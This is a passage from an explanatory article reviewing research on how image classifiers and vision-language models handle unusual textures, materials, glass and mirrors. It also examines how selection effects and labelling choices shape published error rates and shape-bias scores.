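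The size of the drop is partly due to the comparison including only images that the network had got right, so accuracy began at 100%, and some of those right answers were fragile. In simple poses on a white background, the network recognised every image of the lemon but only 17.5% of the bowl images and 13.4% of the mug images. When a network is right that rarely, almost any alteration could change its answer. In a separate test, Leclerc and colleagues changed only the liquid inside the mug, and the network's answer stayed the same for 20.7% of the viewpoints. A control with a harmless change, such as a mug in a different plain colour, would have shown how much of the drop was due to the animal skins.

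Animal skins are also an extreme choice, because ImageNet has classes for zebras, tigers and leopards, and an animal's coat is strong evidence for its class. A teapot with a tartan pattern might cause fewer errors than one with zebra stripes.

Leclerc and colleagues checked whether their renderings predict how the network classifies real objects. For each object, they picked five rendered scenes that the network got right and five that it got wrong, rebuilt them in a real studio and photographed them with a phone. In 85% of cases, the network was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both. But these objects had their normal surfaces, so the check covers pose and position but not unusual materials such as crocodile skin. Agreement also tended to be lower for metal objects such as the hammer, whose reflections are harder to simulate.

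### The same animal in blue, grass or stone

*PUG* (2023), from researchers at Meta and in Montreal, has a better comparison. They built their scenes in Unreal Engine, software for making video games. One of their datasets shows 32 kinds of animals with their usual coats, coloured blue or red, or covered in grass or stone. Ten vision-language models, several of them versions of CLIP, had to pick the right caption for each picture from a list with one caption per animal, such as "A photo of a camel". The table summarises the scores for single animals on a plain salt flat, with averages calculated from the ten published scores.

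| Surface | Average of ten models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.7% | 57.8% | 94.5% |
| Blue or red | 59.7% | 42.2% | 84.4% |
| Grass or stone | 56.6% | 39.1% | 78.1% |

Every model lost accuracy on the changed surfaces, by 9 to 26 percentage points for blue or red and by 15 to 30 for grass or stone. The average model kept 77% of its original accuracy with the new colours and 73% with grass or stone.

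The captions offered only animals, so a model couldn't answer "lawn" or "rock". These losses therefore mostly reflect the absence of the usual coat, whereas in *3DB* the new skin was also evidence for another class. That may be one reason the losses here are so much smaller. The test is also small, as all the scores are multiples of 1/64 or 1/128, which suggests that each is based on 64 or 128 images.

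*PUG* also tested whether the models could choose between a correct caption for a picture of two animals with different surfaces and a caption with the surfaces swapped. The ten models' accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%, and guessing would give 50%. So even if a user offers CLIP "a photo of a leopard-print sofa" as a candidate, the model may not connect the print with the sofa if the picture also contains an armchair.

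A larger dataset from the same researchers covers 151 ImageNet classes with 724 digital objects. It changes one property at a time, and its nine surface settings include the original, plain colours, grass, sky and curtain fabric. The table compares accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on the renderings that varied the surface. BiT is a large CNN, DINOv2 is a ViT trained without labels, and Flava is a vision-language model.

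| | ImageNet photographs | Renderings with varied surfaces |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5% | 27.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 82.3% | 31.1% |
| BiT | 80.3% | 23.4% |
| ViT-Base | 84.3% | 28.5% |
| ViT-Large | 85.8% | 42.9% |
| Swin | 83.6% | 40.1% |
| DINOv2 | 84.5% | 35.0% |
| Flava | 75.5% | 24.2% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 62.9% | 34.4% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 72.8% | 41.1% |

The surfaces explain only a small part of this gap. On renderings that kept the original surface and varied only the object's size, ResNet-50 scored 35.7%, ViT-Large 46.4% and the larger CLIP 50.6%. Most of the gap therefore comes from other features of the renderings, such as the bare setting and the uneven quality of the digital objects. When the surface was changed instead, scores were another 8.7, 3.5 and 9.5 points lower. The true effect of surface is probably somewhat larger, because changing the size also causes errors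 and the surface score seems to include images with the original surface.

### ImageNet-D

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of unusual materials, uses an image generator instead of graphics software to make its images.

They began by giving prompts to Stable Diffusion, a program that turns text into pictures. The prompts combined 113 ImageNet categories with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. A texture prompt might be "A knitted backpack" and a material prompt "A backpack made of leather". Each picture's correct label was the category in its prompt.

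Next, they used three versions of CLIP and an ordinary ResNet-50 as reference models, and kept the pictures that these models failed to recognise.

Finally, graduate students checked the labels, followed by 679 qualified workers on Mechanical Turk, who completed 1,540 rating tasks. Each task contained hidden checks, such as a ladle presented as a chair and pictures that appeared twice, and Zhang and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who failed one. The finished set has 4,835 images, of which 3,764 have unusual backgrounds, 498 unusual textures and 573 unusual materials.

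The table shows top-1 accuracy for models that did not take part in the selection.

| | ImageNet | Texture images | Material images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 62.8% | 11.5% | 12.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 57.2% | 10.6% | 12.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 67.7% | 13.7% | 13.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 69.2% | 13.9% | 18.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 67.0% | 14.1% | 13.3% |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 69.2% | 13.1% | 12.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 65.0% | 12.3% | 13.8% |
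| ViT-B/16 | 72.1% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.7% | 14.1% | 15.5% |
| CLIP (ResNet-101) | 62.5% | 21.3% | 25.8% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 64.1% | 33.3% | 30.4% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 68.0% | 22.9% | 29.3% |

Eight other CNNs scored between 8.6% and 12.7% on the texture images and between 9.6% and 15.7% on the material images.

Zhang and colleagues also gave chatbots that accept images an easier task, choosing between the correct label and one wrong label, so guessing would score 50%. MiniGPT-4 scored 72.5% on both sets. LLaVa-1.5 scored 67.3% on textures and 67.1% on materials. One version of LLaVa-NeXT scored 64.6% on textures and 60.4% on materials, and another scored 46.7% and 54.1%. The original LLaVa did worse than guessing on both sets, with 40.5% and 36.3%. Scores below 50% are possible because the wrong label was the incorrect category that a version of CLIP had ranked most likely.

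### Why selecting failures inflates the error rate

It would be easy to read the table as saying that a ResNet-101 misidentifies 86% of objects with unusual textures. But the selection step had removed the pictures that the reference models found easy. A small example shows how much difference that can make. Suppose that models A and B both classify 1,000 pictures and that each makes 60 errors, 45 of them on the same pictures:

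| | A is right | A is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| B is right | 925 | 15 |
| B is wrong | 15 | 45 |

Classifier B gets 60 of 1,000 pictures wrong, an error rate of 6%. If a researcher keeps only the 60 pictures that classifier A got wrong, B fails on 45 of them and its error rate rises to 75%. The increase comes entirely from the selection of pictures, and the 75% measures how much B's failures overlap with A's.

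The human check was necessary because selection also raises the share of bad labels. If 20 of the 1,000 generated pictures don't match their prompts, both models will seem to be wrong on all 20, so these pictures make up 2% of the full collection but 33% (20 of 60) of the selected pictures.

Zhang and colleagues' own figures show the same effect. Before the selection, the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP named 94.0% of the texture pictures and 93.8% of the material pictures correctly, so its error rate was about 6%. Because it was one of the four reference models, it necessarily fails on the selected pictures. CLIP scored only 74.6% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, probably because the generated pictures tend to show one object clearly and their 113 categories don't require telling dog breeds apart.

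The 6% isn't a reliable estimate of the error rate on unusual surfaces either. Nobody had checked the labels at that stage, so some of the errors may come from the image generator rather than the classifier. On the other hand, the prompts paired every category with every texture and material, so many of the images show ordinary objects, such as a leather backpack, and these easy cases lower the error rate.

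In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues selected ordinary ImageNet photographs in the same way, keeping those that the reference models got wrong. The ViT-B/16 version of CLIP scored 11.1% on these photographs, against 21.9% on all of ImageNet-D. MiniGPT-4 scored 65.2% against 72.0%, and LLaVa 41.4% against 49.7%. The researchers present this as evidence that generated images can expose failures about as well as natural ones. The results also mean that selection alone can produce scores this low, without unusual backgrounds, textures or materials.

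Even comparisons between models are risky on ImageNet-D, because a model that resembles the reference models will share more of their failures. This may be why CLIP ViT-B/32 scores higher than CLIP ViT-B/16 on the texture images (33.3% vs. 22.9%), although it is weaker on ImageNet. ImageNet-D is a useful collection of hard cases, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

### Is the original label still fair?

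Disagreeing with a label is an error only if the label is right, and a new material can change what an object is. To check the labels, Zhang and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers whether they could recognise the labelled object in each picture and whether it could be used as that object. According to the paper's main text, a picture qualified if the answer to either question was yes. A paper teapot might qualify because of its shape, even though it couldn't be used to make tea.

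The first question is also easier than the classifier's task. The workers saw the label, a definition and a link to Wikipedia before they answered. Someone asked whether a picture shows a ladle may agree even if their first guess would have been "bowl". Geirhos and colleagues, by contrast, had people choose among 16 categories without a hint. Asking people to name the ImageNet-D pictures without showing them the label would be a fairer comparison.

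Bad labels alone can't explain the low scores, though. Zhang and colleagues report 91% agreement on a sample of the images. If the other 9% were all mislabeled, a perfect classifier would still score about 91%, far above the 12–33% that most models in the table reached.

A few labels in the rendered datasets are plainly unfair. The 151 classes in *PUG* include wooden spoon, stone wall and tile roof, and a stone wall covered in grass texture is arguably a hedge. Such classes are too rare to affect the average much. It is harder to judge whether the label is fair for a lemon with zebra stripes in Leclerc and colleagues' set, because a lemon's outline doesn't identify it very well. Neither dataset includes scores from people, so nobody knows how many of the objects a person would name correctly. The labels are most reliable for things like hammers and elephants, which have distinctive shapes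 and names that don't imply a material.

### Does texture explain errors on real photographs?

Real photographs avoid the problems of rendering and image generators, but researchers can't change an object's surface in a photograph and keep everything else the same. *Err on the Side of Texture* (Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2024) instead tried to identify the texture in each photograph and compare accuracy between textures.

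They first worked out which textures a classifier associates with which objects. They showed a ResNet-50 362,880 artificial pictures of 56 kinds of texture, such as striped, waffled and fluffy, and recorded which ImageNet class it chose. Let $N_{ij}$ be the number of pictures of texture $i$ that it named as object $j$. Two shares follow from these counts:

$$PT_{ij} = \frac{N_{ij}}{\sum_j N_{ij}}, \qquad PO_{ij} = \frac{N_{ij}}{\sum_i N_{ij}}$$

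If the network calls 60 of 100 striped pictures "zebra", $PT$ is 0.6. If it says "zebra" 80 times across all the textures, $PO$ is 60 / 80 = 0.75. The Texture Association Value combines the two:

$$TAV_{ij} = PT_{ij}\,(1 - TH_i)\; PO_{ij}\,(1 - OH_j)$$

$TH_i$ and $OH_j$ are entropies, which measure spread. $TH_i$ is zero if the network gives every picture of texture $i$ the same label, and it grows as the labels spread over more objects. $OH_j$ measures the spread of textures that the network labels as object $j$. A high association value therefore means that the network pairs the texture and the object almost exclusively with each other.

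Many of the strongest links between textures and objects make sense, such as grids with window screens and waffled surfaces with waffle irons. Others come from coincidences in the training photographs, such as the link between paisley and aprons, although an apron can have any pattern. The network also assigned object labels with close to 100% confidence to more than 25,000 of the texture pictures, or roughly 7%, even though the pictures contained no object.

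Hoak and colleagues then assigned each real photograph the texture whose row of association values had the highest cosine similarity to the network's probabilities for that photograph. A class's dominant texture was the one assigned to most of its photographs. Across eight networks, accuracy was up to 66% higher on photographs with their class's dominant texture than on the others, and confidence was up to 40% higher.

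Hoak and colleagues also applied the method to ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. More than 90% of these had a texture that didn't match the dominant one for their true class. In up to 60%, the texture matched the dominant one for the class the network wrongly chose. They conclude that texture bias explains these errors.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the method infers the texture from the classifier's output probabilities, not from the pixels. For example, suppose a network has two classes, honeycomb and zebra, and two textures whose association values are (0.9, 0.1) for "honeycombed" and (0.1, 0.9) for "striped". If the network gives a photograph of a zebra probabilities of 0.8 for honeycomb and 0.2 for zebra, the cosine similarity is 0.99 with "honeycombed" and 0.35 with "striped". The method therefore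 assigns the photograph a honeycombed texture, whatever the animal's coat looks like, and would do the same if the background had caused the error. As a result, it will tend to assign the "wrong" texture to photographs that the network misclassifies, and this effect will be strongest in a set made up of errors.

Hoak and colleagues compared the texture names assigned by their method with human judgements. Ten graduate students looked at 200 ordinary ImageNet photographs each and picked the best of four texture names, one from the method and three chosen at random. They picked the method's name in 61% of cases, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Agreement was above 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed". For some photographs of coiled snakes, the students picked "swirly", while the method assigned "flecked", which describes the pattern of the scales.

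So the assigned textures are often present. But the students judged ordinary photographs, not the ones in ImageNet-A, and a method given the information that a photograph shows a long-haired dog can label it "hairy" without measuring any hair. A more convincing test would have people name the texture in each photograph first and compare the network's accuracy afterwards. The study shows that texture alone can trigger a confident answer, but it can't show what share of errors on real photographs texture causes.

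### The cow-shaped mug

Classifiers have handled real products designed to look like animals better than texture bias would suggest. In *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) used sets of three related things, such as a cow, an ordinary mug and a mug that looks like a cow. The networks mainly grouped the cow mug with the other objects rather than with the animals, as people did when they judged the pictures. In brain scans, however, part of people's visual cortex responded to the cow mug more as it did to the cow than as it did to the ordinary mug.

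Networks can therefore separate a lookalike from the animal it imitates. This is consistent with the results with zebra-striped teapots, because telling objects from animals is a much coarser task than choosing the right label from 1,000. For example, a glazed surface and a handle may be enough to rule out a live cow but not to identify a mug.

### What error rate does this support?

None of these studies measured how often unusual surfaces cause errors in everyday photographs. That depends on how common such surfaces are as well as on how badly they affect the classifier:

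$$\text{extra errors} = s \times d$$

Here $s$ is the share of photographs that show an object with an unusual surface, and $d$ is the accuracy lost on those photographs. The studies estimate only $d$, and their estimates vary widely. The ten vision-language models lost about 20 points on average when an animal's coat changed. ResNet-50 lost about 9 points on the varied renderings, while ResNet-18 lost nearly all its accuracy on household objects covered in animal skins.

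If 1% of photographs show an unusual surface and the classifier's accuracy is 20 percentage points lower on them, the overall error rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points. That would be hard to notice in a general photo library. For a shop that sells novelty furniture, the share of unusual surfaces might be 50%, and the same classifier would make 10 more errors per 100 photographs. The evidence suggests that classifiers make substantially more errors on unusual surfaces, but any single figure for ordinary use would be a guess until someone measures how often those surfaces appear.

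## What happens with glass, mirrors and shiny surfaces?

Mirror and glass have no surface colour of their own (Tamura, Higashi and Nakauchi, 2018, *Dynamic Visual Cues for Differentiating Mirror and Glass*), so a classifier can't learn a typical texture for them as it can for fur.

A simplified formula for the brightness of one pixel shows the difference:

$$I = \rho E + tB + rS$$

The brightness of a point on an object can be modelled as the sum $\rho E + tB + rS$. $E$ is the light falling on the surface, and $\rho$ is the share that the surface scatters in all directions. $B$ is the brightness of whatever lies behind the object, and $t$ is the share that passes through. $S$ is the brightness of whatever lies in the mirror direction, and $r$ is the share reflected. Matt paint has only the $\rho E$ term, which depends only on the object and its lighting. Polished metal has almost only the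 $rS$ term, and clear glass has both $tB$ and $rS$.

A clean window pane seen straight on lets through roughly 92% of the light and reflects 8%. If the garden behind it has a brightness of 100 and the room in front 50, the pane has a brightness of 0.92 × 100 + 0.08 × 50 = 96, which is hard to tell from an open window. If the garden's brightness falls to 2 at night while the room stays at 50, the pane's brightness is 1.8 + 4 = 5.8, and the glass acts as a dim mirror because most of that light is reflected from the room.

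### One kettle in three materials

Suppose a shop sells the same kettle in matt red paint, in chrome and in glass.

| Cue | Matt paint | Chrome | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | Clear unless the background is a similar red | Usually clear, but can blend into surroundings that it reflects | Thin bright or dark lines where the edge bends light, faint elsewhere |
| Spout, handle and lid | Visible through shading | Visible, but reflections add false contours | Visible, but the far side shows through the near side |
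| Colour and pattern | The kettle's own | Those of the kitchen, bent and squeezed | Those of the wall behind and the water inside |
| Highlights | Faint or absent | Sharp | Small and sharp |

Global shape is still visible in all three kettles, though least reliably in the glass one. Only the painted kettle still shows its own colour and pattern. The reflective kettle may show a nearby fruit bowl, and the glass one may show the tablecloth behind it. These are evidence for some other class, which is worse for the classifier than having no colour or pattern cues.

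A network that relies heavily on surface cues should therefore do badly on such objects. There are signs that older networks did, such as their failures on Baker and colleagues' glass figurines. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) lists "metallic and see-through man-made objects", such as hooks and water bottles, among the hardest classes. Accuracy on the hardest classes was as low as 59.0%, against an average of 94.6%. But hooks and bottles are also often small in the picture, and the same list includes velvet, which is neither shiny nor transparent.

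People rarely confuse mirror with glass. To see whether networks could learn the distinction, Tamura, Prokott and Fleming trained thousands of CNNs on more than 750,000 simulated objects (*Distinguishing mirror from glass*, 2022). Networks and people were both highly accurate on randomly chosen images, but their judgements differed in detail. In the study's preprint (Tamura, Prokott and Fleming, 2019), no network's judgements correlated with people's above 0.6, which is less than people's judgements correlated with each other. People can also use motion, which a single photograph doesn't show. In the 2018 experiments, they told mirror from glass better when the object rotated.

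### Finding glass and mirrors in a photograph

In most work on these materials, the network has to mark every pixel that belongs to glass or a mirror, rather than name objects. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the number of correctly marked pixels divided by the number that were marked or should have been. If a mirror covers 100 pixels and a network marks 90, of which 80 lie on the mirror, the IoU is 80 / (100 + 10) = 73%.

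*Segmenting Transparent Objects in the Wild* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced Trans10K, a set of 10,428 photographs with hand-drawn masks of transparent objects. It covers movable "things", such as bottles and kettles, and fixed "stuff", such as windows and glass doors. The masks include whatever is visible through the glass but exclude objects in front of it, so a network must label a plant as "glass" only when it stands behind the window. The interior of a glass region offers little help because it "has no fixed patterns" (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2021, *GlassNet*). Xie and colleagues argued that the boundary is easier to see because it often has high contrast, and built a network that predicts boundaries first. It reached an average IoU of 72.1% on the hard test images, compared with 69.0% for a strong general method.

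Mirrors pose a further problem because reflections look like real objects. In *Where Is My Mirror?*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2019) showed a standard detector identifying reflected objects as if they were in the room. They collected 4,018 photographs with mirrors, called MSD, and trained MirrorNet, which compares each small region with its wider surroundings to find where the content breaks off. MirrorNet scored 79.0%, compared with 30.8% for simply marking the places where mirrors usually hang. It failed where the reflection contrasted too little with the scene around it. Every photograph in MSD contains a mirror, so the score doesn't measure how often a network would find mirrors in rooms that have none.

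Later methods added other cues. *Glass Surface Detection* (2025) lists several for mirrors:

- the symmetry between an object and its reflection
- nearby sinks and dressers
- differences in fine detail inside and outside the frame

They work less well for glass, which often lacks a clear border and mixes its reflection with the view behind it. Glass detectors instead use faint reflections, boundaries and "ghosting", the doubled reflection from the front and back of a pane.

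Almost all of these cues involve context or contours. To find glass, a network must detect that two neighbouring regions don't fit together, which is a different task from recognising a texture.

### How well do current detectors do?

In *Glass Surface Detection Grounded in 3D Visual Geometry*, Lu, Chang and colleagues (2026) retrained earlier methods under the same settings and compared them on four sets of photographs. SAM2 and SAM3 are versions of Segment Anything, Meta's general-purpose model for outlining objects. The table gives the IoU.

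| | GDD | GSD | HSO | Trans10K, fixed glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM2 | 82.7% | 73.0% | 71.2% | 81.2% |
| GDNet (2020) | 88.7% | 83.0% | 79.3% | 88.3% |
| GhostingNet (2025) | 91.2% | 86.7% | 83.0% | 89.7% |
| SAM3 | 92.9% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| GlassWizard (2025) | 93.3% | 90.4% | 87.9% | 92.8% |
| Lu and colleagues | 95.6% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 93.9% |

The best method starts from a network trained to reconstruct scenes in three dimensions, on the theory that glass can be detected because it doesn't fit the layout of the room. That network explains only part of the method's lead. When Lu and colleagues replaced it with SAM3's image encoder and kept the rest of their design, the IoU on the combined test images fell only from 93.2% to 92.3%. The method can still fail when a windscreen is so close to the camera that little of its surroundings is visible.

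Mirror detection has improved in the same way. *SAM3-UNet* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapted SAM3 to mirrors and reached 94.3% on the MSD dataset and 80.4% on the PMD dataset, where MirrorNet had scored 58.5%.

These scores all come from models trained on glass or mirrors. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything Model (SAM) Meets Glass*, tested the original SAM without such training. It scored 48.5% on GDD and 51.6% on MSD, even though they counted only the region that best overlapped the correct answer. It often outlined objects behind the glass or reflected in the mirror and missed the surface. On PMD, where mirrors tend to be further away and their edges easier to see, it scored 64.8%, about the same as specialised networks of the time.

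A mirror detector trained on one dataset may miss many mirrors in another. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (2026) ran two released versions of HetNet, a mirror detector from 2023, on 123 images from a dataset that neither was trained on. The version trained on PMD marked 96.7% of the mirrors, while the one trained on MSD marked only 40.7%. GDNet, a glass detector, marked 87.8%, perhaps because glass and mirrors interrupt the scene in a similar way. These figures don't count ordinary surfaces marked by mistake.

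### Is that a chair or a reflection of one?

A system may need to work out what is really in the room as well as find the mirror. *When Depth Lies* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten vision-language models with questions about 1,011 images containing mirrors, windows, water and other reflecting surfaces. In one task, the model had to decide whether an object was visible directly, only as a reflection, or both. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 37.4%. People scored 85.1% from the photographs alone, and guessing would score 12.3%.

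An object counts only if the model answers three related questions about it correctly, so a model that got each question right 72% of the time, independently of the others, would score only 37% (0.72³). Models still score far below people, and failure to find the mirror can't explain much of the gap, because the models received images with the reflecting surface already marked. Yin and colleagues tested one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on both plain and marked photographs, and its scores were nearly the same (32.2% and 32.6%).

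### AppCon-Bench: the same material in another light

A brushed-steel ball looks dull under a cloudy sky and shiny in a workshop with bare lamps, yet people often see that it is the same steel. Psychologists call this ability material constancy. *APPCON-BENCH* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) tested it in 12 open-weight vision-language models and 420 people.

Each rendered image showed a single object on a wooden surface, with one of 135 materials, ten shapes and six kinds of lighting. The 135 materials were made by giving each of 15 base materials nine combinations of roughness and metallic properties. The shapes were a sphere, a blob, and spheres with ridges or bumps of different sizes. The five tasks had 3,000 trials in total, and each trial got seven human answers and seven from every model.

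In the first task, the participant sees a reference object and picks which of two candidates has the same material. The candidates differ from the reference in either lighting or shape. The second task adds more images as context, and the third adds another wrong candidate. In the fourth, up to two of six candidates match, and the participant selects all the matches. In the fifth, the participant sees two objects and judges whether they have the same material, which looks glossier and which looks more metallic.

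Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues scored the fourth task with F1 because the score needs to penalise both extra and missing choices. F1 is $2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)$, where $TP$ counts correct choices, $FP$ wrong ones and $FN$ missed ones. Someone who selects one correct object and two wrong ones, and misses one match, scores 2 / (2 + 2 + 1) = 0.4.

| Task | People | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Guessing |
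|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two candidates | 80.2% | 77.0% | 75.7% | 49.9% | 50% |
| Two candidates, with context | 77.3% | 74.5% | 65.4% | 49.5% | 50% |
| Three candidates, with context | 63.7% | 59.5% | 54.8% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| All matches among six (F1) | 0.476 | 0.443 | 0.423 | 0.219 | – |
| Same material or not | 63.3% | 68.3% | 71.2% | 47.4% | – |

People did better than every model in the first four tasks, but the best model came within about four percentage points of human accuracy in the three tasks scored by accuracy. LLaVA-1.6, an older model, did no better than guessing in those tasks.

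Qwen3.8 had more trouble with changes in shape, while people had more trouble with changes in lighting. In the first task, Qwen3.8 scored 79.9% and people 77.3% when only the lighting changed. When only the shape changed, Qwen3.8 scored 74.1% and people 83.1%. The next two tasks showed the same pattern. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues suggest that the artificial shapes may partly explain this pattern.

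They also report that people and the best models largely agree on which trials are hard. But the rank correlation for Qwen3.8 was 0.51, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty and 0 no relation. This moderate agreement still leaves many trials that are easy for people and hard for the model.

The claim that models make good use of context is less convincing. It rests on the 20% of trials where each model scored lowest in the first task, on which accuracy rose once context was added. Some of those scores were low partly by chance and would probably have improved on any second attempt. Across all trials, Qwen3.8, Gemma-4-31B and people did worse with context, slightly in some cases and clearly in others.

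In the fourth task, most models chose too many objects in 40–50% of trials, compared with 30% for people. People chose exactly the right set in 21% of trials, while Qwen3.8 did so in 11%.

Qwen3.8 showed a related tendency to answer "same" in the last task. When people said that two objects differed in both gloss and metallic look, they called the material the same in 14% of cases. Qwen3.8 did so in 39.5%, for pairs whose material properties did differ. This makes its higher accuracy in that task harder to interpret, because a tendency to answer "same" helps whenever the pair matches. People often made the opposite error. When the material properties were identical, they reported a difference in gloss 62.8% of the time if the lighting changed and 36.6% if the shape changed. Qwen3.8 responded to lighting about as much as people did, but reported a gloss difference for only 22% of shape changes.

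### Does a missed material mean a missed object?

The objects in AppCon-Bench have no everyday names, so a model's failure to match two steel blobs doesn't directly show whether it would recognise a steel kettle. Naming an object and judging its material are separate tasks, and a network can learn either without the other. For example, Prokott, Tamura and Fleming (2021), in *Gloss perception*, trained networks to sort more than 70,000 rendered scenes of familiar objects into mirror-like and nearly matt ones, which doesn't require knowing what the objects are. Conversely, a classifier could mistake a chrome kettle's material for plastic and still recognise the kettle by its spout and handle.

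The material pictures in ImageNet-D are labelled only with the object, so a wrong answer doesn't show whether the classifier misjudged the material, the shape or something else.

Material does matter for naming an object when the object's outline depends on it. If a network mistakes a glass door for part of the corridor behind it, as the first SAM often did with glass, it has no separate region to label as a door. Material also matters when the name implies it. A mirror has no shape of its own beyond its frame, so a network must recognise that the surface is reflective to identify it as a mirror.

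*Shaken, Not Stirred* (2025) compared ready-made detectors, which accept any object name as a prompt, with a small network retrained on photographs of drinking glasses. The ready-made detectors were worse at finding glasses and practically useless at telling types of drinking glass apart. The paper concludes that they don't understand the concept of a drinking vessel made of glass, but faint edges could produce the same result in a detector that did.

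Showing the same cups in opaque china would help separate the two explanations. A fuller test would render one set of objects in matt paint, chrome and glass, keep the pose and room fixed, and have classifiers identify both each object and its material.

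## Are newer models less misled by texture?

On the original cue-conflict images, most models tested since 2020 name the shape more often than ResNet-50 does, though still less often than people do. But a higher shape bias doesn't prove that a model recognises shapes precisely. Models from 2024 and 2025 made several times as many mistakes as people did when asked to find the same shape in a new position and material.

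### Scores since 2020

In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of unusual images, and Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) summarise the results in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* A few newer kinds of training, including CLIP's, gave models a higher shape bias than standard training did, but it was still well below that of people. Models trained on at least 14 million images came close to human accuracy on the unusual images overall, and two exceeded it, but none came close on blurred images, which lack fine texture.

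Other comparisons from 2021 found that ViTs follow shape more than CNNs do. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) cites that work and reports its own scores for many models on Geirhos and colleagues' cue-conflict images. The shares of shape and texture answers in the table are calculated from the shape bias and the share of answers that matched either cue.

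| | Year | How it answered | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | ImageNet classes | 15% | 52% | 22.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 2020 | ImageNet classes | 29% | 35% | 45.4% |
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 2021 | Closest class name | 15% | 57% | 20.8% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 2021 | Closest class name | 49% | 32% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4V | 2023 | Lettered options | 33% | 36% | 47.9% |
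| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 2023 | Lettered options | 53% | 30% | 64.1% |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna-7B) | 2023 | Lettered options | 53% | 19% | 73.8% |
| Qwen-VL Max | 2024 | Lettered options | 53% | 32% | 62.4% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 2024 | Lettered options | 61% | 28% | 68.3% |

People had a shape bias of 95.9% in the original experiment. The rise here comes mainly from models naming the shape more often. InternVL-Chat did so in four times as many images as ResNet-50. Kim and colleagues warn that poorer recognition of texture can also raise shape bias, which explains why InstructBLIP has the highest in the table. It named the shape less often than InternVL-Chat, but it also named the texture less often.

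Some published scores don't belong in such a table because they are calculated differently. For example, *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), a study of training networks to rely on shape, reports the median of the per-category scores. Suppose a network gives the shape answer in 10 of 100 decisive cases for cats, 8 of 10 for clocks and 9 of 10 for chairs. The usual formula gives 27 / 120 = 22.5%, but the median is 80%.

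Larger models still hadn't closed the gap with people by 2024. Google published a ViT with 22 billion parameters (adjustable weights) in 2023, but Gavrikov and colleagues, who cite it, still described image generators as the only models known to reach human levels.

### Image generators as classifiers

That result comes from a study by Jaini, Clark and Geirhos. A generator such as Stable Diffusion learns to remove noise from a picture using a caption. To use one as a classifier, researchers add noise to the test image and have the program estimate that noise once for each candidate caption. The caption that gives the smallest error is the answer. If the error for a cat with elephant skin is 0.30 with "a photo of a cat" and 0.33 with "a photo of an elephant", the answer is "cat".

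The noise may explain part of the preference for shape, because it hides fine texture before it hides the outline. According to Gavrikov and colleagues, Jaini's group also trained ordinary ResNets on images with similar noise, and the networks' shape bias rose drastically. So a network may not need to be able to generate images to score high on shape bias.

*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) tested hybrid models, which learn to classify images and to model what images look like at the same time. It also reports that generative models lean much more towards shape than traditional CNNs do. The purely generative version gave erratic answers, but only because the part that names the classes had random weights.

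### Architecture, data or captions?

The ViT version of CLIP differs from the 2015 ResNet-50 in at least three ways. It is a transformer, it learned from hundreds of millions of images instead of 1.3 million, and it learned from captions instead of class labels. Any of these could have raised its shape bias.

The clearest evidence is for an effect of architecture. OpenAI trained CNN and ViT versions of CLIP on the same captioned images. In Gavrikov and colleagues' tests, the two CNNs had shape biases of 20.8% and 25.4%, while the ViT-L/14 scored 60.2%. The ViT is also larger, which could explain part of the gap, but size doesn't have a consistent effect. In a later family of CLIP-like models, the 8-billion-parameter model had a lower shape bias than the 5-billion-parameter one (56.6% versus 62.5%), although it recognised more of the images.

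However, transformers don't always favour shape. The shape bias of one version of CLIP's ViT-L/14 dropped from 59.8% to 32.1% after further training on ImageNet. The design was the same, so the change must have come from the training, as in Hermann, Chen and Kornblith's experiments with ResNet-50.

The evidence on whether training with language makes models rely less on texture is mixed. CLIP's ResNet-50 had a slightly lower shape bias than the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels (20.8% against 22.3%), even though it had learned from captions and from far more images. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) compared image encoders trained with and without guidance from language. On cue-conflict images made from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the standard encoders mostly followed texture, while the guided ones relied much more on shape. This comparison comes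 closer to isolating the effect of language, but it uses small images and a different kind of training from CLIP's.

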